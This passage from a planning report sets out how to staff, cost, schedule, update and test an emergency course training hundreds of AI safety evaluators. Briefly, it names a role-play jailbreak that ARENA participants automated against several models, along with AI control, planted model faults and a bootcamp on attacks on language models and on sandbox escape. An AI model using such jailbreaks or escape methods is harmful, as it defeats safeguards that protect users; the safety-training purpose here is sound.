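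Daniel Filan, a senior manager at MATS, estimates in a post by Rocket and colleagues that each research manager there has roughly six fellows. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026) says that a senior manager starts by leading three or four others, and that such a team supports 20 to 64 fellows.

| Role | Published ratio | Needed for 300 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors, counted by head | 120 fellows to about 100 mentors | 250 |
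| Mentors, counted by time | 2 hours a week for each fellow | 15 full-time |
| Research managers | About 6 fellows each | 50 |
| Senior research managers | 3 or 4 managers each | 13–17 |
| Teaching assistants | 1 for 21 participants, or 2 to 6 for 29 | 15–62 |

MATS fellows estimate that they get 18% more done because of their research manager, so a manager with six fellows adds about as much as one extra fellow. Filan thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that we can take these estimates at face value. If they are right, fifty research managers would be worth having, especially since the course could bring them in from technical teams outside AI safety.

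### Whether mentors are the limit

MATS has had far more offers from mentors than it could use. For its winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take only 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some with lower ratings to keep a range of subjects. The number of places and MATS's standards for mentors limited the program. The applicants wanted an average of 2.6 fellows each, and at that rate 300 recruits would need about 117 mentors instead of 250.

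This is hard to reconcile with the complaints of employers interviewed in late 2025, who said they had too few senior people. Teichman, who conducted the interviews for MATS, reports that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls. But a MATS mentor takes on a fellow for about three months, with help from a research manager, while an employer commits to someone for much longer. Some of the larger organisations in the interviews clearly had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on staff numbers.

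So there are probably more willing mentors than the employers' complaints suggest. An emergency would still reduce the number, because someone who would take three fellows in normal times may have no spare hours in the week a dangerous model appears. The 87 applicants were also offering to supervise people chosen through a very selective process, often on the mentor's own subject. MATS didn't ask how many recruits mentors would take in an emergency, so the organisers should ask them in advance.

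### When a recruit's work repays the staff time

The net gain from one recruit, in weeks of an experienced researcher's work, is roughly:

gain = *p* × *v* × (*T* − *s* − *r*) − *m*

The part in brackets is the number of weeks left for work after selection and training. The formula multiplies it by the chance that the recruit becomes useful and by the value of a useful recruit's week, then subtracts the staff time. All the values below are assumptions, some better supported than others.

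| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of recruits who become useful | 0.7 | Weak. Nine of 15 TARA graduates whom Broeren mentions found a fellowship or safety role within a year, which is a different thing |
| *v* | A useful recruit's weekly output, compared with an experienced researcher's | 0.4 | None; a guess |
| *T* | Weeks from the decision to run the course until the deadline | 26 or 12 | Two examples |
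| *s* | Weeks of selection | 2 | A target, much faster than ARENA or MATS |
| *r* | Weeks of training | 8 | Within the earlier estimate of 4–10 weeks for learning to build evaluations |
| *m* | Weeks of experienced staff time used | 1.5 | 2 hours a week for 24 weeks, plus 12 hours for selection and reviews |

If the deadline is 26 weeks away, 16 weeks remain for work, and the course gains 0.7 × 0.4 × 16 − 1.5, or about 3.0 weeks of experienced work per recruit. If the deadline is 12 weeks away, only two weeks remain, and the course loses about 0.9 weeks per recruit. For 300 recruits, the total is a gain of almost 900 weeks with the longer deadline and a loss of about 280 with the shorter one.

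The course breaks even when *T* equals *s* + *r* + *m*/(*p* × *v*), which here is about 15.4 weeks. This is later than the time to usefulness, when a recruit's work first becomes worth more than the help it needs, because the work must then make up for the help the recruit had earlier. If selection took 14 weeks, as it did for ARENA's earliest applicants, break-even would come at 27.4 weeks, after the longer deadline had passed.

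The formula treats *m* as fixed, which overstates the loss in short emergencies. In the 12-week case, two hours a week over the ten weeks after selection adds up to only 20 hours. Adding the 12 hours for selection and reviews would make *m* 0.8 instead of 1.5 and shrink the loss to about 0.2 weeks. Break-even then comes at about 13 weeks. In an emergency shorter than ten weeks, nobody finishes training, so the course produces no work and loses whatever staff time it has used.

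### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. The ranges are judgments about what could plausibly happen.

| Assumption | From worst to best | Gain at 26 weeks | Break-even in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a recruit's week (*v*) | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 7.5 | 31.4 to 12.7 |
| Weeks of selection (*s*) | 14 to 1 | −0.4 to 3.3 | 27.4 to 14.4 |
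| Staff weeks used (*m*) | 4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 4.0 | 24.3 to 11.8 |
| Share who become useful (*p*) | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 19.4 to 14.2 |
| Weeks of training (*r*) | 12 to 3 | 1.9 to 4.4 | 19.4 to 10.4 |

With 26 weeks available, the value of a recruit's work matters most, largely because nobody has measured it and so the range of estimates has to be wide. In a long emergency, organisers should care more about giving recruits valuable jobs than about cutting a week of lessons.

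A 12-week deadline reverses this. Even if recruits' work were twice as valuable as assumed, the course would still lose 0.4 weeks per recruit, because each would have only two weeks to work. Cutting training from eight weeks to three turns the loss into a gain of about 0.5 weeks. A week saved in selection is worth exactly as much as a week saved in training. TARA took about seven weeks from announcing its first round to starting it, even though it had only 46 applicants and held no interviews. At that speed, the eight-week course wouldn't break even until week 20.

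Choosing an easier job for recruits, such as only running existing evaluations, changes several assumptions. In this example, selection takes one week and training two, 80% of recruits become useful, each useful recruit does 0.2 of an experienced researcher's work per week, and each recruit takes half a week of staff time. The course breaks even at 6.1 weeks, so in a six-week emergency its net gain is close to zero. If written project briefs cut staff time to 0.3 weeks per recruit, 300 recruits would produce a net gain of about 54 weeks of experienced researchers' work in those six weeks. In a 12-week emergency, the net gain is 0.9 weeks per recruit even without the briefs.

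On these figures, the short course stays ahead of the eight-week course for deadlines of up to about 28 weeks. If mentors' time grows with the length of the emergency, the eight-week course catches up a few weeks sooner. The result depends heavily on valuing a recruit's week at 0.2. If AI agents already run most of the tests and a recruit's week is worth only 0.1, the short course breaks even after about nine weeks and falls behind the eight-week course at about 18.

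### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying one recruit's gain by 300 assumes that a large group works as smoothly as a small one, which Brooks's law gives good reason to doubt. Suppose ten people lead the response, each recruit reports one result a week, and every leader spends ten minutes on each report. Each leader would then spend 50 hours a week reading all 300 reports. Research managers would therefore have to combine the reports, and some of the recruits' findings would be left out.

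Recruits can also do harm, but the formula counts an unsuccessful recruit's output as zero. If one recruit in 20 made a mistake that took experienced staff ten weeks to fix, the average loss would be half a week per recruit, a sixth of the gain in the 26-week example. Wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe could do far more harm, and it makes little sense to measure that harm in weeks of staff time.

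The timing of the mentors' lost work matters too. If each recruit takes 1.5 weeks of experienced staff time, 300 recruits take 450 weeks. If half of that falls in the first ten weeks, the response loses the equivalent of 22 or 23 full-time researchers for that period, before any recruit finishes training. A team of 50 would lose nearly half its capacity at the start, when it may be making its most important decisions. The formula gives equal weight to an hour lost in week 3 and an hour gained in week 25, but in most emergencies the earlier hour would be worth more.

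### A timetable with early exits

The organisers won't know on the first day how long the emergency will last, so they shouldn't commit everyone to eight weeks of training. The timetable below lets recruits leave the course for an easier job as soon as they can do it. Weeks count from the decision to run the course, and all the headcounts are assumptions.

| Weeks | What happens | Who moves on |
|---|---|---|
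| 1–2 | The organisers invite 510 people and arrange contracts and accounts; 375 take the three-day trial; mentors choose the project briefs | 300 start the course |
| 3–4 | Main dangers, Inspect, scoring, reading transcripts, planted faults, a supervised test | First exit: 180 start running existing evaluations; 20 leave |
| 5–7 | Threat modelling, AI control, designing a test for a model with a known fault | Second exit: 30 go back to existing evaluations or take starter tasks on a project |
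| 8–10 | Recruits build a new evaluation; a mentor reviews the design and the first results | Third exit: 70 start building new evaluations |
| 11–26 | Emergency work, with weekly spot checks | Anyone whose results fail the checks moves to an easier job |

The number of invitations is based on ARENA's dropout rate and an assumed trial failure rate of one in five. Both rates could be higher with only a few days' notice.

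At the end of week 4, the organisers should decide again whether to train anyone further. If the deadline is in week 12, the 100 people who would continue should run evaluations instead, because they can start at once and the full course would leave them only two weeks to work. If the emergency looks likely to last six months, the longer training is worthwhile for people who have done well.

The early exits also save mentors' time. In the example project brief, a recruit used 45 minutes of a mentor's time over three days, or an hour and a quarter a week. If all 210 recruits outside the new-evaluation group needed that much and the 70 building new evaluations needed two hours, the total would be about 400 hours a week, which would take 10 full-time mentors instead of 15. Two-thirds of the mentoring would go to people with the easier jobs, so better briefs for those jobs would save more time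 than extra help for the most advanced recruits.

In the late 2025 interviews, some employers suggested something similar, four-week work trials that would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The first exit from the emergency course would come after only two weeks of lessons, but the work that follows would serve as a longer trial, and mentors could use it to decide whom to train for harder jobs later.

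### One mentor each, teams, or graduates as teachers

Giving each recruit their own mentor is the hardest arrangement to set up, because the organisers would have to find 300 mentors, agree on standards with all of them and keep them informed as the emergency changed. But each mentor would spend only a couple of hours a week on it, and recruits could ask someone who knew their project well. This might suit the few people building unusual evaluations, but it would be wasteful for someone repeating a standard test.

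Teams need fewer mentors. LASR Labs puts three or four people under one supervisor, so 300 recruits would need 75 to 100 supervisors. If each mentor spent three hours a week with a team of four, the total would be 225 hours a week, less than six people's full-time work. MATS planned something similar for winter 2024–25, when the median fellow was to share a mentor with two others. The disadvantage is that a team of four answers only one question, and if the mentor has misunderstood it, all four waste their time. Teams still seem better for building evaluations, because one member can repeat another's run before the mentor sees it.

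Graduates can take over much of the teaching, and the programs already hire people who know the course from experience. TARA wanted its first teaching assistant to have experience of ARENA, MATS or something equivalent, according to *Apply to be a TA for TARA*, a notice from AIS ANZ, the Australian and New Zealand group that launched the program. Teachers for TARA's second round of 2026 must have strong machine learning skills and have completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum, according to TARA's *One week left* (2026). The duties listed in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Teaching Assistant* include fixing software problems, reviewing project proposals and standing in for other assistants.

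An emergency course could start small and let each group teach the next. With one assistant for every ten recruits, three experienced assistants could teach 30 people in the first two weeks of lessons. Ten of those graduates could then teach 100 people, and 17 graduates could teach the remaining 170. The course would need three outside assistants instead of 30.

With staggered starts, the average recruit would begin almost three weeks later than if everyone started together. Using the figures for the short course, that delay would lose about 140 weeks of experienced work across the 300 recruits, while saving only 54 weeks of teaching assistants' time. If the organisers can find 30 assistants, everyone should start at once.

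The course team could probably recruit 30 assistants. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, so 30 would be less than 2% of that year's graduates. Some graduates would be needed more as researchers, and not all would know the exercises, but the team could sign up 60 in advance and expect half to come. Graduates of the emergency course could then replace them for any later group. Starting with 30 students might still be sensible if nobody had rehearsed the course, because a serious mistake in the material would waste 30 people's time instead of 300.

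Approving new test designs and interpreting surprising results would remain the mentors' job.

### What the course would cost

Published figures give a rough idea of the cost. MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley, and senior managers there earn $160,000 to $200,000.

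The estimate below follows the timetable for 26 weeks. It uses the middle of each salary range for managers. Because there is no full-time figure for teaching assistants, it uses the bottom of the research managers' range for them.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' pay | 280 people for 24 weeks and 20 for two, at $1,250 a week | $8.5 million |
| Computing | The same weeks, at $1,000 a week | $6.8 million |
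| Research managers | 50 managers and 13 senior managers for 24 weeks | $4.7 million |
| Teaching assistants | 30 people for eight weeks | $0.6 million |
| Total | Excludes mentors' pay, housing, meals, travel and offices | About $20 million |

This comes to about $3,000 per recruit per week. ARENA's funding provides a partial check. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave ARENA £817,200, then worth about $1 million. The grant page doesn't list the number of runs covered, but ARENA counts its seventh run as part of its "2025 grant period" and compares it with the two before it. If the grant paid for all three runs, which had 84 participants, it came to about $11,900 per participant, or $2,400 a week. If it paid for only the fifth and sixth, it came to about $3,600 per participant per week.

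MATS costs at least as much. Two Open Philanthropy grants provided $2,321,550 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort, or about $29,000 for each of the 80 planned fellows. MATS also had other donors, so this isn't the full cost.

Pay is the least certain item. The MATS stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, much less than most experienced software engineers in the United States earn. Doubling it would add $8.5 million to the budget. Employers might lend their staff and keep paying them, which would shift most of this cost from the course to the employers but not reduce the total.

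If each recruit produced the three-week gain from the 26-week example, the course would yield about 900 weeks of experienced work at roughly $23,000 a week, or $1.2 million a year. That is expensive, but a team in an emergency can't hire experienced researchers for that many weeks when most of them already work on safety. The organisers should compare the price with that of AI agents instead. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid in model fees, $23,000 would keep 34 agents running day and night for a week, not counting the computers they use. For any task that agents do reliably, the course would be a poor use of money.

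## Keeping the course current and testing that it works

An emergency course could be partly wrong within months of being finished. Before an emergency comes, AI agents will learn to do more tasks reliably, and the models, software and threats in the course's exercises will change. After its seventh run, which ended in February 2026, ARENA wrote that leading methods in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months".

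### What ARENA has kept and what it has replaced

ARENA has changed some of its subjects much more than others since its second run, in 2023.

| Subject | Second run, 2023 | Seventh run, early 2026 | Eighth run, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 days | 5 days, optional | 5 days, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days | 5 days, with activation oracles and attribution graphs added |
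| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days | 5 days, with verifiable rewards added |
| Training at scale | 4 days | None | None |
| Evaluations | None | 5 days | 5 days, with AI control added |
| Alignment science | None | None | New sets of exercises, without a week of their own |

The oldest subjects have lasted best. Participants in all three runs studied how transformers work and the same main reinforcement learning algorithms, though ARENA now covers the first three subjects in 15 days instead of 20. Most of the new material builds on these basics. It includes activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity; attribution graphs, which trace which internal features led to an answer; and verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The ninth run keeps the same sequence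 of weeks.

This is less reassuring for an emergency course, which mostly needs the newer subjects. ARENA added evaluations, AI control, emergent misalignment and investigator agents after 2023, so the emergency course will probably go out of date faster than ARENA's course as a whole.

Newer material also tends to be rougher. Participants in the eighth run told ARENA that the evaluation exercises were less polished than those in earlier weeks and gave less immediate feedback. In 2023, participants gave the structure of the reinforcement learning and training at scale chapters median scores of 6 and 5 out of 10, compared with 9 for transformers and interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall thought a large part of the reason was that these chapters were less polished, because fewer people had tested them. By 2026, several participants were praising the reinforcement learning lectures for their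 clarity. ARENA had many chances to improve that chapter, but an emergency course can be improved before it is needed only if somebody rehearses it.

It is also easy to add material without removing any. ARENA added at least two topics to the interpretability week for its eighth run without lengthening the week, and some participants said they got through only about half of the exercises. Whoever revises an emergency course should remove a lesson for each one they add.

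Some gaps in a curriculum last for years. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to put more emphasis on scalable oversight after the 2023 run. Three years later, it was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add, along with red-teaming, more AI control, and working with coding agents.

### Separating what lasts from what doesn't

Experimental design, debugging and statistics change slowly, so the course team can write these lessons carefully once and then rarely revise them. Whichever model recruits are testing, they have to know when a difference between two small samples may be chance. Some ARENA participants asked for more on these subjects, including clearer guidance on baselines, statistical significance and what makes an evaluation strong.

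Many exercises combine a lasting method with details that soon go out of date. For a capstone project in 2023, ARENA participants automated an attack that gets around a model's safeguards by having it play a character. The attack drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B. People can still learn from how the participants tested it, but we can infer little from the results about the models of 2026. If the course team stores model names, prompts and expected results separately from the explanations, someone can replace them without rewriting the lesson.

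The intervals below are judgments.

| Part of the course | What makes it out of date | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design, debugging, statistics | Very little | Once a year |
| Dangers and threat models | New incidents and new abilities in models | Every three months, and after a major incident |
| Expected results of exercises | Companies change or withdraw models | Every month, by running the exercises again |
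| Installation, Inspect, model interfaces | Software updates | Every week, automatically |
| The jobs themselves | Agents become able to do them | Every six months |

One named person should be responsible for the course and have the authority to cut material from it. ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026. An emergency course is shorter, so half of one person's time might be enough, with a deputy who can take over.

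ARENA's staff see new people use the material every few months. ARENA began its sixth run on 1 September 2025, and the next three runs started 18 to 20 weeks apart. The owner of an emergency course has no participants to prompt a revision, so the three-month review should have a fixed date.

At each review, the owner should install everything on a clean computer, ask people who run evaluations what they now do differently, and give the exercises to a current AI agent. If the agent finds every planted fault, the owner should plant harder ones, or perhaps the job no longer requires recruits.

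Old copies are another risk. ARENA has moved its exercises to a new website but left the old pages online, without updates, so that links to them still work. Someone could study from an old page without realising it is outdated. A review date at the top of every lesson would make this less likely.

### The module that has to wait

Nobody can write the final module until they know what the emergency is. The module should take recruits about half a day and explain what people have seen the suspect model do, how to access it, which conversation format it uses, which project briefs apply and what recruits must not do. The course team can prepare a template with these headings in advance.

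When the emergency begins, one member of the response team and one member of the course team could fill in the template while the organisers select recruits. These two should mark which statements are guesses and update the module every evening. Another member of the response team should check each version, because a mistake would reach 300 people at once.

### Rehearsing with staff who didn't write the course

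ARENA's own runs are a poor test of whether the material works without the people who wrote it. Callum McDougall, David Quarel and James Hindmarch wrote most of the new material for the eighth run, and all three also taught or led the program. TARA's teachers didn't write the material, but they have to know ARENA's curriculum well.

Two students ran ARENA's curriculum in Finland. In *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, they write that they were always reacting to problems, and that a proper plan and regular meetings would have saved a lot of time. A rehearsal should therefore test the instructions for staff as well as the exercises.

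For example, the organisers could invite engineers from the screened pool on a Thursday and start with 12 of them on Monday. Staff who had no part in writing the course would run it from the written instructions. The course's writers could watch but not answer questions, because their answers would hide gaps in the material. Staff would log every question, how long the engineer had been stuck and what solved the problem. They would switch off the AI tutor for one day to see whether the engineers could manage with only the written hints.

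The log matters because general feedback can be hard to act on. About ten of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth run criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast, while about as many praised them. A record of where each person got lost would be more useful to whoever revises the lecture.

Twelve people are enough to find the common problems. If one recruit in five gets stuck on an exercise, the chance that at least one of the 12 will is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. For a problem that affects one recruit in 50, the chance is only 22%. But that problem would stop only about six people in a course of 300, and the teaching assistants could help them.

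At the earlier estimate of $3,000 per recruit per week, a three-week rehearsal would cost about $108,000. The organisers could hold two a year, one of them with a six-month-old copy of the course. If recruits got stuck much more often with the old copy, the owner would know that the reviews are worth the effort.

### The AI Security Bootcamp

The AI Security Bootcamp (AISB) is a short, intensive course with a practical exercise that could serve as a test. It first ran in London for four weeks, from 4 to 29 August 2025. It taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers, according to AISB's *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*.

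For the second run, in Singapore in April 2026, AISB planned just seven days and 10 to 12 places. It wanted security professionals with at least five years of experience. They didn't need to know anything about AI, because they would learn the basics of machine learning before they arrived. Each day would cover a different subject, such as attacks on language models, protecting model weights, or designing a sandbox that a model can't escape from. Even this one-week course had a five-week gap between the application deadline and the first day.

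Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a similar bootcamp in London, organised by BlueDot Impact. Applications closed in July 2026, but the listing doesn't give the course's dates or length. No results from any of the three bootcamps appear to be public.

The one-week course could cover less than the four-week course because its students already knew security and needed to learn only what is different about AI. The four-week group knew AI but had to learn security. An emergency course could make the same distinction and give experienced security engineers a separate one-week version.

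In Singapore, participants were to analyse the threats to an AI system on the first day, then attack and defend it later in the week. The organisers of a similar course could end it by giving participants an unfamiliar system and counting the weaknesses each person found. They could also give the same task to applicants on a waiting list and compare the results to see whether the week had helped.

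### Measuring whether recruits can do the work

A fair test of the emergency course would also need a comparison group. Suppose the organisers choose 60 suitable volunteers and randomly assign half to start at once and half to start two weeks later. The second group spends those two weeks working alone with the project briefs, the software documentation and an AI agent, since that is probably how people would begin in a real emergency if there were no course. Both groups take the same test before the second group starts the course.

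The test should use tasks nobody has seen in training. Each person could run an unfamiliar evaluation and then check two reports by an agent, one with serious faults and one without any. The sound report would identify people who have learned to suspect everything. Experienced researchers would mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. Everyone should fill in the same form, or the markers will recognise the report format the course teaches.

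With 30 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.26 standard deviations. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.72 standard deviations, so it could miss a moderate one. It would cost around $540,000, at $3,000 per person per week with two paid weeks for the first group and four for the second. That is less than 3% of the estimated cost of the full course.

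Staff should also record how much time they spend on each recruit once the recruit starts real work. The project lead can estimate how long the recruit's work would have taken an experienced researcher, ideally before learning how long the recruit took. Here is an invented example for one recruit.

| Week | Staff hours used | Value of the work, in experienced hours | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
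| 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −10 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | +4 |

This recruit becomes useful in week 3, and by the end of week 5 their work has made up for the staff time they used. Eight hours of value in a 40-hour week is 0.2 of an experienced researcher's output. The staffing estimate used the same figure for people running existing evaluations, but it was a guess that records like these could replace.

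### Why the easier measures mislead

In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed measuring learning by scoring capstone projects instead of asking participants how much they had learned. The criteria included depth of understanding and whether someone else could repeat the result. ARENA's reports on its two 2026 runs still rely mainly on surveys.

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. Participants in TARA's first round gave it an average recommendation score of 9.43 out of 10, but we can't tell from that score whether their evaluations were sound. Between ARENA's seventh and eighth runs, average enjoyment fell from 9.7 to 8.8, yet participants reported slightly larger gains in evaluation skills. The eighth group had a 40-minute commute and slept without air conditioning through several heatwaves, which may explain part of the lower score.

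Job numbers are no better as evidence that the training works, because all six people with confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end of the eighth run had their offers before it began.

Shortening a course is a good opportunity to test it better. Abuhamad and his co-authors cut an AI security course from 12 workshops to six, with 78 participants across the two versions. They report that participants' knowledge improved, based on surveys before and after the course and on their own observations. A blind test of both groups on the same unfamiliar task would have better shown what people lost in the shorter course.

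The scores given to MATS fellows' written research plans were only weakly related to mentors' ratings, though such scores look more objective than survey answers. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another of the unsigned analyses, compares the two in three consecutive cohorts of 72, 98 and 86 fellows and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a fellow with an above-average plan also had an above-average rating about 57% of the time in the first cohort and 52% in the third, compared with 50% by chance.

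The decline may not be real, since the difference between the first and third correlations is only about 1.1 times its standard error and MATS changed the marking scheme between cohorts. The plans may also show something worthwhile that mentors don't rate, but the scores barely predicted publications either, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the cleaner measure. That is probably right, but mentors know whose work they are rating, and many chose the fellow themselves. Reviewing plans is still worthwhile because it can catch mistakes before a recruit spends three days on a bad experiment, but the score shouldn't be used to decide whose results need less checking.

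### Warning signs during a real run

Organisers won't have time for a controlled study during an emergency, but they can watch for signs that the course is failing. The thresholds here are judgment calls, and a rehearsal should improve them.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of recruits open the full solution to the same exercise | The exercise is unclear or out of date | Skip it until the owner fixes it, that evening if possible |
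| Several recruits get the wrong figure on a test with a known result | A model or the software has changed | Set aside recent results from that test and find the change |
| Recruits find planted faults in lessons but fail spot checks at work | They have learned what the planted faults look like | Give them different faults and more supervised practice |
| Two recruits repeat the same run and disagree | The project brief leaves a choice open | Rewrite the brief before anyone else uses it |
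| More than half of the alarms that reach mentors are false | Nobody is repeating the runs first | Have a second recruit repeat each run before a mentor sees it |
| A large group reports no problems for a week | The tests are finding nothing, or recruits are missing things | Slip known faults into their work and see who reports them |
| Recruits need more than two hours of mentoring a week for two weeks | Their jobs are too hard | Move them to easier jobs and pause further training |
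| Project leads rarely use the results | The tests answer the wrong questions | Ask which results affected a decision and drop the other briefs |

The timetable depends on 280 of the 300 recruits being ready to work or continue training at the end of week 4. If fewer than 200 are ready, the course is probably at fault, since all the recruits passed the three-day trial. Lowering the pass mark would only leave the mentors with unprepared recruits. The head of the emergency response should decide whether to continue the course, because people who have spent a year preparing it will find it hard to stop.
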